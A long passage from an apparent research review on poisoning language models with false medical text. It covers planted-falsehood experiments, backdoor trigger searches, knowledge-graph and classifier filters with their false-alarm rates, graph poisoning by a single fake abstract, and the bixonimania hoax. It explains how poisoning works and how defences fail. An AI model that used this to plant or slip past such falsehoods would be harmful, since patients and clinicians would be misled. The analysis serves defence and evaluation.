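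Later training without the falsehood did not help either. After 2,048 updates on text that didn't mention the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with a planted capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

### A false story without its false number

In the Australian bushfire experiment, a search for the exact planted number, 183, would have missed more than half of the false answers. Police had taken action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The false posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. False accounts of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on these posts, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

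Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number of people and the wording separately. They trained models on passages in which either 24 or 183 people were described as either charged with arson or arrested for it. Each combination produced 12 answers.

| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
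| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the false story from the wording, even when the number was correct. Vaccine misinformation often has a similar structure. An article might give the correct number of deaths reported after vaccination but say that vaccination caused them. Testing a model only on the number would not reveal the error.

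Models also repeated the number less often later in training, but its influence on decisions remained. In the first bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people had been charged and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. Between an early and a late point in training, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86, because many replies changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong, so the false posts explain only part of the error.

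Giving the models accurate information with the question worked better. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from models trained on false posts claimed arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. This result is more encouraging for retrieval than the one from Alber and colleagues, probably because the supplied text directly contradicted the false claim.

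### What a better medical test would ask

The experiments tested nonclinical decisions, in which a fixed rule picked a city or compared a number with a threshold. A doctor weighs a patient's history, other evidence and the harm a mistake could do, so the percentages can't predict how often a poisoned model would change a patient's treatment. Researchers can still test medical models the same way, by asking about a claim directly and then setting a task that depends on it.

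For the dangerous drug pair, a tester could first ask in several wordings whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, then describe a patient who takes warfarin and has a sore knee, and ask what the patient should take for the pain. The same case without warfarin would show whether the model was responding to the interaction or just avoiding ibuprofen for everyone. Experts would need to read the full answers, since a model may name a suitable drug and still give a false reason for it.

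The patient notes that Yang and colleagues used come closest to such a test, and they exposed very large changes that the exams had missed. But the researchers knew which recommendations to check. A hospital that doesn't know what an attacker planted would need to ask about many subjects, including rare diseases and new drugs.

The number of questions the hospital needs depends on how small a change it wants to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% on one subject, it would need about 36 questions for each of the two models it compares. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 questions per model, or more than 17,000 for a test that covers 60 subjects.

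## Detecting and filtering false medical text

A hospital can check each of a model's answers before anyone acts on it, since it can't test the model on every medical subject in advance. If the hospital has a copy of the model, it can also look for signs of tampering in the weights. Developers can try to remove false text before training.

### Checking an answer against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models, without clear success. They also built a tool that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triplets such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". In an invented example, a model writes, "Aspirin relieves headaches and treats hemorrhagic stroke." The second claim is dangerous because a hemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse.

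GPT-4 first turns the sentence into triplets, here "aspirin, relieves, headache" and "aspirin, treats, hemorrhagic stroke". It doesn't judge whether they are true.

A program then looks for the closest entries in the graph. The group used BIOS, a graph that software compiled from PubMed's papers and abstracts, and removed synonyms to leave 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. An answer will often use different words from the graph, so a small language model called MedCPT converts each term into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places terms of similar meaning close together. MedCPT learned to do this from records of which articles people clicked after searching PubMed. A common measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

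cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "relieves" is (0.9, 0.1), "may treat" is (0.8, 0.2) and "may diagnose" is (0.1, 0.9). The similarity between "relieves" and "may treat" is 0.99, while the similarity between "relieves" and "may diagnose" is only 0.22. The program would therefore match "relieves" to "may treat", just as it can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma".

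Finally, the program looks up the matched triplets in the graph. If the graph contains "aspirin, may treat, headache", that claim passes. The graph does not contain "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", so the program flags that claim. One failed triplet seems to be enough to flag a whole passage, which would explain why the check caught 81.3% of harmful triplets but 91.9% of harmful passages.

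The program must handle negation separately because almost all statements in the graph are positive, and embeddings tend to match "does not treat" with "may treat". When it finds negative wording, it reverses the result. It accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because the positive version is missing from the graph.

### How often the check flags sound passages

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly (accuracy). Alber and colleagues don't report how often it flagged sound passages, but we can calculate that rate from the three figures in their table.

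Let h be the number of harmful passages in every 1,000. The check misses 0.081h of them and correctly flags 0.919h. At a precision of 80.3%, it must also flag 0.919h × 0.197 / 0.803, or 0.2255h, sound passages. An accuracy of 78.1% means 219 errors, so

0.081h + 0.2255h = 219

which makes h about 715. The other 285 passages were sound, and the check flagged about 161 of them, or 56%.

This problem is hard to see in the F1 score the group reports, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The check scored 85.7%, but a program that flagged every passage would have scored 83.4%, because 71.5% of the passages were harmful.

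The same calculation works for the alternatives that the group tried. For all four rows, it gives 71% or 72% as the share of passages that were harmful, which suggests that the method is sound.

| Knowledge graph | Embedding model | Harmful passages caught | Sound passages flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | MedCPT | 91.9% | 56% |
| BIOS | BioClinicalBERT, trained on hospital notes | 92.8% | 80% |
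| BIOS | BERT, trained on general text | 92.8% | 83% |
| UMLS | MedCPT | 94.5% | 92% |

The versions that caught slightly more harmful passages did so by flagging nearly everything. UMLS did worst because it mostly links synonyms. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

Some of the false alarms probably come from the way GPT-4 extracts triplets. A row labelled "manual", apparently for triplets that people extracted, implies a false-alarm rate of only 22%, but also a different mix of passages. The program was right 99.4% of the time when the group skipped extraction and tested it on triplets taken from the graph and scrambled false ones. Matching therefore works well when the graph contains the fact, but this test could not detect gaps in the graph because every true triplet came from it.

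In practice, far fewer than 71% of a model's answers would be harmful. If 7% were, the check would catch about 64 of the 70 harmful answers in every 1,000, but it would also flag about 525 sound ones. Only one in nine flagged answers would be harmful. A hospital could still use the check to decide which answers a doctor should read first, but blocking every flagged answer would make the chatbot nearly useless.

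### Why a check on answers doesn't work as a data filter

If false documents are rare in the training text, most of the documents the same check flags there would be sound. In a corpus of 100 million documents where one in 100,000 is false, a check that performed as it did on the test passages would flag 919 of the 1,000 false documents and about 56 million sound ones, so about one flag in 61,000 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the check would have to flag fewer than one sound document in 100,000.

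A developer could delete every flagged document without reviewing it. About 43.5 million documents would remain, 81 of them false, and the proportion of false documents would fall to roughly a fifth of its original level. But this would remove more than half of the corpus. Accurate pages about rare diseases would be among the most likely to be deleted, because the graph contains little about those diseases. They are also the subjects on which accurate training text is already scarcest.

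The false-alarm rate would probably also rise, since documents are longer than answers and one failed triplet may be enough to flag a document. If an accurate passage has a 56% chance of a false alarm and each triplet fails independently, an accurate document with four times as many triplets has a 96% chance. Many accurate documents also mention false claims to refute them, which could cause more false alarms.

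### New findings and other gaps

This check cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one that is missing from the graph. An older graph has no triplet for what a newly approved drug treats, so the check may flag every accurate answer about that drug. The embedding step may instead match the drug to an older one with a similar name or use, and the check would then compare the answer with facts about the wrong drug. Alber and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge triplets for comparison, and told it to answer "false" whenever a claim was still under debate. This rule is cautious, but it would also reject recent findings.

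The program's handling of negation causes the opposite error, accepting a false statement. If the graph doesn't yet include the fact that a new vaccine prevents a disease, the program finds no match for the positive claim, reverses the result and accepts the statement that the vaccine does not prevent it. Gaps in the graph therefore tend to make the check flag accurate recommendations and pass false denials, a kind of misinformation the group planted.

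Other falsehoods don't fit into a triplet. A vaccine may have a certain rare side effect, so "vaccine, may cause, side effect" passes even if the answer makes the side effect sound common. "Ibuprofen, may treat, pain" is also true, but it leaves out whether the patient takes warfarin. Checking facts may also miss bad advice. In Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city experiments, some models gave the right answer about a fact and then made wrong choices that depended on it. Similarly, a model might recommend a needless scan without making a false statement that a program could find.

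### When the graph itself is poisoned

Software that compiles a knowledge graph from papers can also take in a false one. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested how much damage a single false paper could do. (This is not the group that poisoned models with advice about hospital patients.) Their system, Scorpius, writes a fake abstract that promotes a chosen drug for a chosen disease. They added each fake abstract to 3,818,528 real ones and built a graph of drugs, diseases and genes from the mix.

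Drug researchers use such graphs to rank drugs by how relevant they seem to a disease. A single invented abstract moved the promoted drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs. In a simpler test, the group added one false link directly to the graph, and the share of promoted drugs ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%.

One abstract among millions can have this effect because most pairs of drugs and diseases have no link. The software settles conflicting reports about a pair by majority vote, so if only one paper connects the two, that paper decides the result. This is an extreme case of the topic share. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and a graph built from preprints, which aren't peer reviewed, was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from reviewed papers. Larger and more varied graphs were less vulnerable, but could still be manipulated.

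The group tried two defences. A program that removed suspicious links worked well at its strictest setting but also removed many genuine links, which made the graph less useful. A check by GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the invented abstracts, even at a strict threshold.

Nobody seems to have tested Scorpius against the answer check of Alber and colleagues, which looks up triplets rather than ranking drugs. That check may be even easier to fool, since a false claim passes if its triplet appears in the graph even once. The graph, BIOS, is built from PubMed, so an attacker would have to get a paper published there. But a false paper that did get in could both train the model to make a false claim and add the triplet that lets the claim pass the check.

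### Signs of poisoning in a model's weights

The group that fine-tuned models on harmful advice about hospital patients also looked for traces of it in the weights of Llama-3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues had used low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product corrects them:

W′ = W + BA

Among versions trained on 0%, 50% and 100% harmful answers, the biggest correction weights tended to be larger in versions trained on a higher share, especially in B.

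The researchers suggest that moving a model away from its usual behaviour requires larger changes to its weights. If so, the measure shows how unfamiliar the new answers were, and a hospital that trained a model on its own unusual but sound procedures might see the same pattern. The researchers also point out that nobody can tell whether a model's weights are too large without a clean version for comparison. The method is even less useful against false articles in pretraining, which leave no separate correction to measure.

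Yang and colleagues tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking its correction weights. The attack success rate for needless X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, which is still very high. The success rates of most other attacks changed less.

It is also unclear what the repair did. The published formula replaces each weight x with x(1 − αe^(−x)), where α is at most 0.016. This shrinks weights near zero by at most about 1.6%, and all of them by nearly the same percentage, although the stated aim was to shrink large weights more. A change this small is unlikely to have much effect, and the formula may be misprinted.

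### Asking again in other words

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the test questions before the poisoned models answered them. Across all tasks, the rewriting lowered the attack success rate by an average of 42.65% for GPT-4o and 16.87% for Llama-3.3 70B. A hospital could test a model by asking each question in several ways and treating a change in the answer as a warning.

The fine-tuning data for these models always worded each task the same way, so that wording had probably become a weak trigger. When the group included reworded questions in the poisoned training data, the average drop shrank to 10.46% for GPT-4o, and the success rate for Llama rose slightly. False articles on the web also vary in wording, so a model that learned a falsehood from them would probably still repeat it when a question was rephrased. Consistent answers to reworded questions are therefore weak evidence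 that a model is sound.

Showing the answers to another model didn't help either. The researchers report that GPT-4's accuracy at telling clean answers from harmful ones was below 1%. This can't be ordinary accuracy, because guessing between two options would give 50%, and reversing verdicts that were wrong 99% of the time would make them 99% accurate. Perhaps the figure is the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 recognised.

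### Searching a model for a hidden trigger

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues released about 800 deliberately poisoned models for testing detection methods. They made each one by fine-tuning one of six open models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know the trigger. A hospital that downloads an open model is in much the same position.

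The simplest method worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each one into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model.

The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It ranked lower in the other 11, sometimes because the attack had hardly worked. Three other searches were more sophisticated, using the model's gradients to construct a phrase. They never found the trigger, but they did find other phrases that made the model misbehave.

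False alarms were common in some models. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the search recovers the trigger wherever the attack is effective.

To separate planted triggers from other phrases that cause misbehaviour, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the input and the weights interact in producing a behaviour B, such as refusing a harmful request:

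M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights and x for the input. The researchers compared the size of M with and without each candidate token. Planted triggers tended to reduce M sharply, while most misleading tokens did not. Discarding every token that left M above 80% of its original size removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all of the real triggers. The paper also mentions a threshold of 70%, and it isn't clear that either threshold was fixed before the researchers saw the results, so the method may separate triggers from misleading tokens less well on new models.

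The test made the trigger easier to find than it would be in practice, because the list of candidates always included it and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. A full search of the same vocabulary for a two-token trigger would involve trying 576 million combinations.

One of the four attacks is much closer to false medical text. It had no trigger phrase and taught models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. The strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model, and in no more than 3% of answers about other subjects. Hughes and colleagues say that a search over tokens can't find this attack unless the tester already suspects the target. A model that had learned false claims about a drug would behave similarly, with the drug's name as the trigger. A tester could ask the model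 about each drug on a list, but would then need experts to judge whether the answers were wrong, because some drugs deserve a negative description.

One benchmark, TruthfulQA, showed a possible sign of poisoning. It tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Poisoned models' scores differed from those of clean versions by up to 10%, while scores on other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% on average. TruthfulQA scores rose after some attacks and fell after others, so a tester without a clean version for comparison wouldn't know what score to expect.

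Cutting out parts of the model did not reliably eliminate the planted behaviour. Removing half of the model's components reduced one attack, which made models negative in tone, from 46% to about 26%, but also lowered the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. This suggests that the planted behaviour was spread through the weights about as widely as general knowledge.

### Tracking where text comes from

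A developer can't easily tell whether a document is true, but can record where it came from, when a crawler collected it and who could write on the page. If someone later discovers a false article, these records show which models trained on it. *Poisoning the Genome*, a study of attacks on models trained on DNA sequences, calls for similar records of where genomic data came from and who has handled it.

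Because quality filters assess whole pages, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate user comments from the main text when they extract a page, then remove the comments or filter them more strictly. Few pages have comments, so this would remove little text, though some of it would be useful, such as patients' accounts of side effects. The software would also have to recognise comments reliably on very different websites.

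They also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By their counts, this would affect about 0.8% of pages. An attacker could register accounts, but registering would make the attack slower and easier for website owners to notice.

Another proposal is to compare versions of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as higher risk. This could catch a sudden wave of similar comments across thousands of sites. It would also flag ordinary new discussion, which is likely to increase when a drug is approved or an epidemic begins. It would miss comments already in the earliest version. Graf and colleagues haven't tested how well any of these changes would work. None of the changes would stop someone from publishing a whole website of false articles.

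Giving more weight to trusted sources has limits too, because those sources can contain fabricated papers. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, looked for papers from paper mills, businesses that fabricate research papers and sell authorship. They trained a small language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones, then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers listed in PubMed. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%.

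In tests with equal numbers of fabricated and genuine papers, the model classified 91% correctly. But the researchers cite an estimate that only about 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills. If the share in cancer research were no higher, at most three in ten flagged papers would be fabricated, even if the model caught every fabricated paper. The share in cancer research may well be higher. The researchers call a flag a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct.

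The model may also have learned differences that have little to do with fraud. Many of the genuine examples came from leading journals or Scandinavian institutions, while the retracted papers came from elsewhere. The researchers added papers from China and Taiwan to reduce this bias, but the model still flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. A developer who deleted every flagged paper would lose much real research and keep honest papers whose conclusions later turned out to be wrong.

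### Filters that look for unusual text

Another approach is to look for documents that differ from their neighbours. This works poorly for false medical articles because a language model can write them in the same style as genuine ones. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which concerns documents that a medical system retrieves, reports that a fluency filter failed because the altered text still read like normal clinical writing.

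Poisoned examples are also hard to filter out of fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 sound ones, all about mathematics. Most settings of these tools found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers.

Such filters can score well because of how researchers build the tests. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters for retrieved documents. At least eight used false documents that shared an artificial feature, and the filters' decisions became unreliable when Kumar and Sahaym removed it. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the filter would actually use.

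A filter may also fail once an attacker knows about it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined three layers of checks on retrieved documents and cut a standard attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. An attacker who had adapted to the first layer succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

### Finding the medical text first

A developer has to find the medical claims in a web corpus before checking them. In *DETER* (2026), a language model sorted documents by subject, and its labels for medical text reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that people had labelled. The definition of "medical" left out public health, pregnancy and wellness. That suited the project's purpose, but a misinformation filter with the same definition could miss articles about vaccination campaigns or miracle diets.

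*InfiMed2* (2026), a paper on a medical model that handles text and images, found a document's subject easier to judge than its quality. Its subject classifier was right about 98.5% of 200 test documents and picked out 22.9 million candidates from three web collections. Removing duplicates left 16.2 million. A second classifier then rated quality on three levels, but it was right about only 72.5% of 255 test documents. This step removed the 2.19 million documents that got the lowest rating or no valid one.

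Cost is another obstacle. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a medical web corpus whose makers scored each document for its medical field, educational quality and density of medical terms, but not for accuracy. They found that producing even these scores for the whole corpus with a large language model would be too expensive, so they trained smaller models to imitate its labels. Human review costs even more, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review written for health systems, describes expert screening of whole training sets as impractical.

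### Having language models check the facts

Language models can judge truth more directly than quality filters do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a test in which a language model checked the facts in 10,000 real documents from a general training corpus. It found an error in 1.81% of them and none in 66.74%. It judged that the other 31.44% made no claims that could clearly be called true or false. If these rates are typical and one document in 100,000 is planted, the check would flag about 1,800 other documents for every planted one in the corpus. Many of those would contain real errors, and a developer might want to remove them anyway, but the check wouldn't distinguish planted documents from ordinary mistakes.

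In the largest recent test on medical text, *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models look for misinformation in Reddit posts about cancer and compared the results with cancer specialists' judgements. The models they selected caught 98% of the false posts, with an F1 of about 0.89. When they ran these models on 133,813 other posts, the models agreed that 1,730 (1.29%) contained misinformation.

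The language models' false-alarm rate appears far lower than the knowledge graph's. The specialists' test set had 400 posts, including 200 that several language models had agreed were misinformation. The specialists confirmed only 161 false posts in total, so at least 39 of those 200, or about a fifth, were false alarms. If a fifth of the 1,730 flags were also wrong, the models would have wrongly flagged about 0.26% of all posts. At that rate, they would raise about 260,000 false alarms in a corpus of 100 million documents with 1,000 planted ones, compared with 56 million for the graph. That is still too many for people to review carefully, but a developer could delete every flagged document and lose very little of the corpus.

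The 98% figure is probably too high. Most of the false posts were in the test set because language models had already flagged them as false, so falsehoods that models tend to miss were underrepresented. Reddit posts are also written casually, and the flagged ones were most often about unproven or alternative treatments. Articles that imitate research may be much harder to catch, as they were for GPT-4 in the Scorpius experiments. A current model with access to reliable sources would probably do better than GPT-4, but no published test seems to have measured this on false medical articles hidden in a training corpus.

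In the same study, two specialists agreed well on whether a post contained misinformation (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but poorly on how risky it was (0.30). A developer who wanted to remove only dangerous falsehoods would therefore have no firm standard for training a filter.

Smaller classifiers cost less to run but need more checking afterwards. *Ask or Answer* (2026) trained one on 1,000 labelled Reddit posts about COVID-19, influenza and HIV, and it reached an F1 of 0.76. Annotators and the classifier together identified 1,161 posts as misinformation, of which 769 remained after checks by a larger model and by people using web searches.

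### Adding sound text

A developer who can't find the false documents can still add accurate ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, found that mixing in clean examples weakened the attack if the developer had enough trusted data. To counter a false medical claim, the added text would have to be about the same subject. In the earlier invented example of a rare disease, 200 false articles made up half of the text about the disease. Adding about 1,600 accurate articles of the same length would reduce that share to 10%.

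Adding accurate articles to the training data avoids false alarms and doesn't require guessing which claim an attacker planted. It would suit subjects with little existing text, where a modest addition makes a large difference and knowledge graphs have the most gaps. The articles would have to come from guidelines, drug labels or specialists, because a language model writing them could introduce errors. No published experiment seems to have tried this on medical misinformation in pretraining.

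## Outside the laboratory: an invented disease, everyday misinformation and whether doctors notice

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what false text they had planted and how much, but nobody has that information about the chatbots people use. The best-known case outside the laboratory concerns bixonimania, an invented disease.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania in March 2024. It supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids in people who get too much blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a language model's answers, she explains in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

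Her team published two blog posts and then two fake papers on a preprint server, a site where scientists post studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Anyone who read the papers could see they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text states that the whole paper is made up.

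Several chatbots nevertheless described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search engine, said it affects one person in 90,000, as Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* recounts. Some of these answers were replies to questions about bixonimania by name, and others to questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

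The disease also got into the medical literature when a paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus cited one of the fake studies. According to Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), the editor retracted the paper because it had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the paper's authors disagree with the decision. Hindustan Times reported that the journal acted only after Nature contacted it. Cureus papers appear in PubMed Central, which Alber and colleagues had counted among the stable parts of The Pile.

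Most accounts of the case draw on a feature that Nature published in April 2026. The date of Copilot's answer comes from the Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), and the date of the first fake paper comes from Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The preprint server's record of the second paper, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), shows when the server posted and withdrew it.

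| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First fake paper |
| 6 May 2024 | Second fake paper |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the paper that cited the disease |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its feature |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second fake paper |

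### Training or search

If the reported dates are right, Copilot repeated the claim 13 days before the first fake paper appeared, so its source could only have been the blog posts or some other early mention. Many reports, including Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, instead say that chatbots repeated the claim within weeks after the fake papers appeared. The exact day of Copilot's answer comes from To Vima, though other accounts also place it in April.

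By 13 April the first blog post was four weeks old. A search engine can index a page in that time, but a developer could hardly have collected and filtered it, pretrained a model on it and tuned that model for release. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) report in *Facts Fade Fast* that the training data for all the models they tested ended in 2023. Those models include GPT-4o, so even a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 could not have learned about bixonimania in pretraining.

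The small number of documents also makes it unlikely that the models learned about the disease in training. Like a trigger phrase, an invented disease has no accurate text competing with it, but Souly and colleagues could not install a trigger with 100 documents, and this disease had only two posts and perhaps a few other mentions. Web search is a much simpler explanation. Perplexity is built around search, and Microsoft lists the web among the sources that today's Copilot uses in addition to its training, although the 2024 version may have worked differently.

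A model could also have made up its answer. Asking what bixonimania is implies that it exists, and a reply calling it intriguing and rare contains no detail specific to the blog posts. Gemini's reference to blue light is harder to explain this way, unless the user had already mentioned it.

Later answers may have come from training, since developers of models released in 2025 could have collected the posts and papers from Common Crawl, the route Osmanovic Thunström had in mind. But the answers from 2026 are hard to interpret. Tangermann reports that in March ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. Unless OpenAI changed the model in between, the weights were the same, so the difference came from randomness in word choice or from different search results.

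About a month after Nature's feature, a columnist for Hindustan Times asked ChatGPT about the disease, and it replied that it did not recognise the term. A web search would have turned up the news coverage, so the model probably answered from its weights alone. If so, it had learned little or nothing about bixonimania. Straight Arrow News found that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all answered that the disease was not real when asked directly. Those answers could have come from news articles about the hoax. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that Google attributed the earlier mistakes to older models, which fits either explanation.

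A tester could find out whether a model learned about bixonimania in training, rather than from a web search, by asking it many times with search turned off. If it still linked bixonimania to blue light without a hint, the claim would be in its weights. The tester should also ask about an equally odd disease name that nobody has ever published, to see how often the model invents a description. Comparing models whose training data ends before and after March 2024 would help too. If the training corpus is open, a researcher could search it for the word.

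Withdrawing the papers and publishing corrections would fix most answers that came from search, but would not correct a claim stored in a model's weights.

### False claims in clinical language

A chatbot that finds a false document can still reject it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in January 2026, tested how often models accept false medical claims that are already in the prompt. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*. (The press release from the group's own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and over a million prompts, without explaining the difference.)

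The false claims came from three sources. The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one fabricated recommendation to each, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. They also collected health myths from social media and used 300 short cases that doctors had written or checked. The models accepted about a third of the false claims overall, including 46% of those in discharge notes but only about 9% of those in casual social media language.

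The gap between 46% and 9% may overstate the effect of clinical language. Live Science describes the comparison as the same claims in two styles, and Omar concludes that models respond to whether a text sounds like a trustworthy source. Style probably does matter, but Mount Sinai's description of the materials suggests that the claims also differed. The social media myths were already in circulation, so the models' training text may well have included articles debunking them. Doctors had made up the false recommendations in the discharge notes, and each one appeared among many sound ones, which would make it harder to spot. To measure the effect of style alone, researchers would have to write each claim in both styles and put it in the same surroundings.

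The study did not change the models' weights, so it does not show how easily false text corrupts a model during training. It is more relevant to retrieval, and to a case like bixonimania if the chatbots found the fake papers by search. *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary from the journal reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, notes that models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. GPT-4o did best but is now an old model, so the overall rate is probably a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

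### Contamination nobody planned

False medical text also gets into training corpora without an attack. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked for it in three open collections, RedPajama, Dolma and C4. They chose 12 keyword pairs representing disputed or debunked claims, such as vaccines and autism, and examined how often documents supported or refuted the link. Counting documents that contain both words isn't enough, because many articles mention vaccines and autism together to deny a connection.

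They found that a non-negligible share of the documents supported the disputed claims, and that models could repeat them. For each claim, they asked the models whether there was any evidence for it and, separately, how the one thing causes the other. The second question assumes the false claim is true, so a model that accepts the claim may be going along with the question as well as repeating its training text. The study had no matched model trained without the false documents, so it can't show how much of the error those documents caused.

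Outdated advice is harder to filter out than rumours because it was often correct when it was written. In 2024, the European Association of Urology recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the association removed this recommendation in 2025, after the drug had lost its US approval for that use. Articles that repeat the 2024 guideline are still online, and their style doesn't show that they are out of date.

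Vladika and colleagues tested whether models give outdated answers. They found 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that updates its reviews of medical evidence as new studies appear, had changed its conclusion. A 2011 review, for example, found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 version found that they may help a little. The researchers had eight models classify each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The models gave the outdated answer in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases.

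A model that picked one of the three answers at random would give the superseded one a third of the time, so these percentages are less alarming than they look. The results also depend on which answer a model tends to give. Always answering "not enough information" would match 46% of the old conclusions and 31% of the new ones, while always answering "supported" would match 30% of the old and 43% of the new. Six of the models fitted the old conclusions slightly better than the new ones, and two fitted the new ones better, which could partly reflect such tendencies. An outdated "not enough information" is also usually less dangerous than an outdated recommendation.

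The training data gives clearer evidence of how old advice could persist. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the corpus used to train the open model OLMo 2, for the titles of the Cochrane reviews. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, probably because other websites have had more time to cite them. A new finding therefore starts with a small topic share, much like a new drug, and may remain outnumbered by older advice for years after doctors have changed their practice.

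A later study, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), suggests that models know current guidelines better than old ones. When researchers asked models what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current version. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, because a model can give outdated advice without being able to say which year it comes from.

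Giving a model the updated guideline helps, but the model doesn't always use it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations and supplied the new text each time. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the change in 90.8% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Of all answers, 80.2% were clinically correct, so some of the incomplete ones were still medically sound. In the strongest model, the gap between recognising a change and fully using it was 20.1 percentage points.

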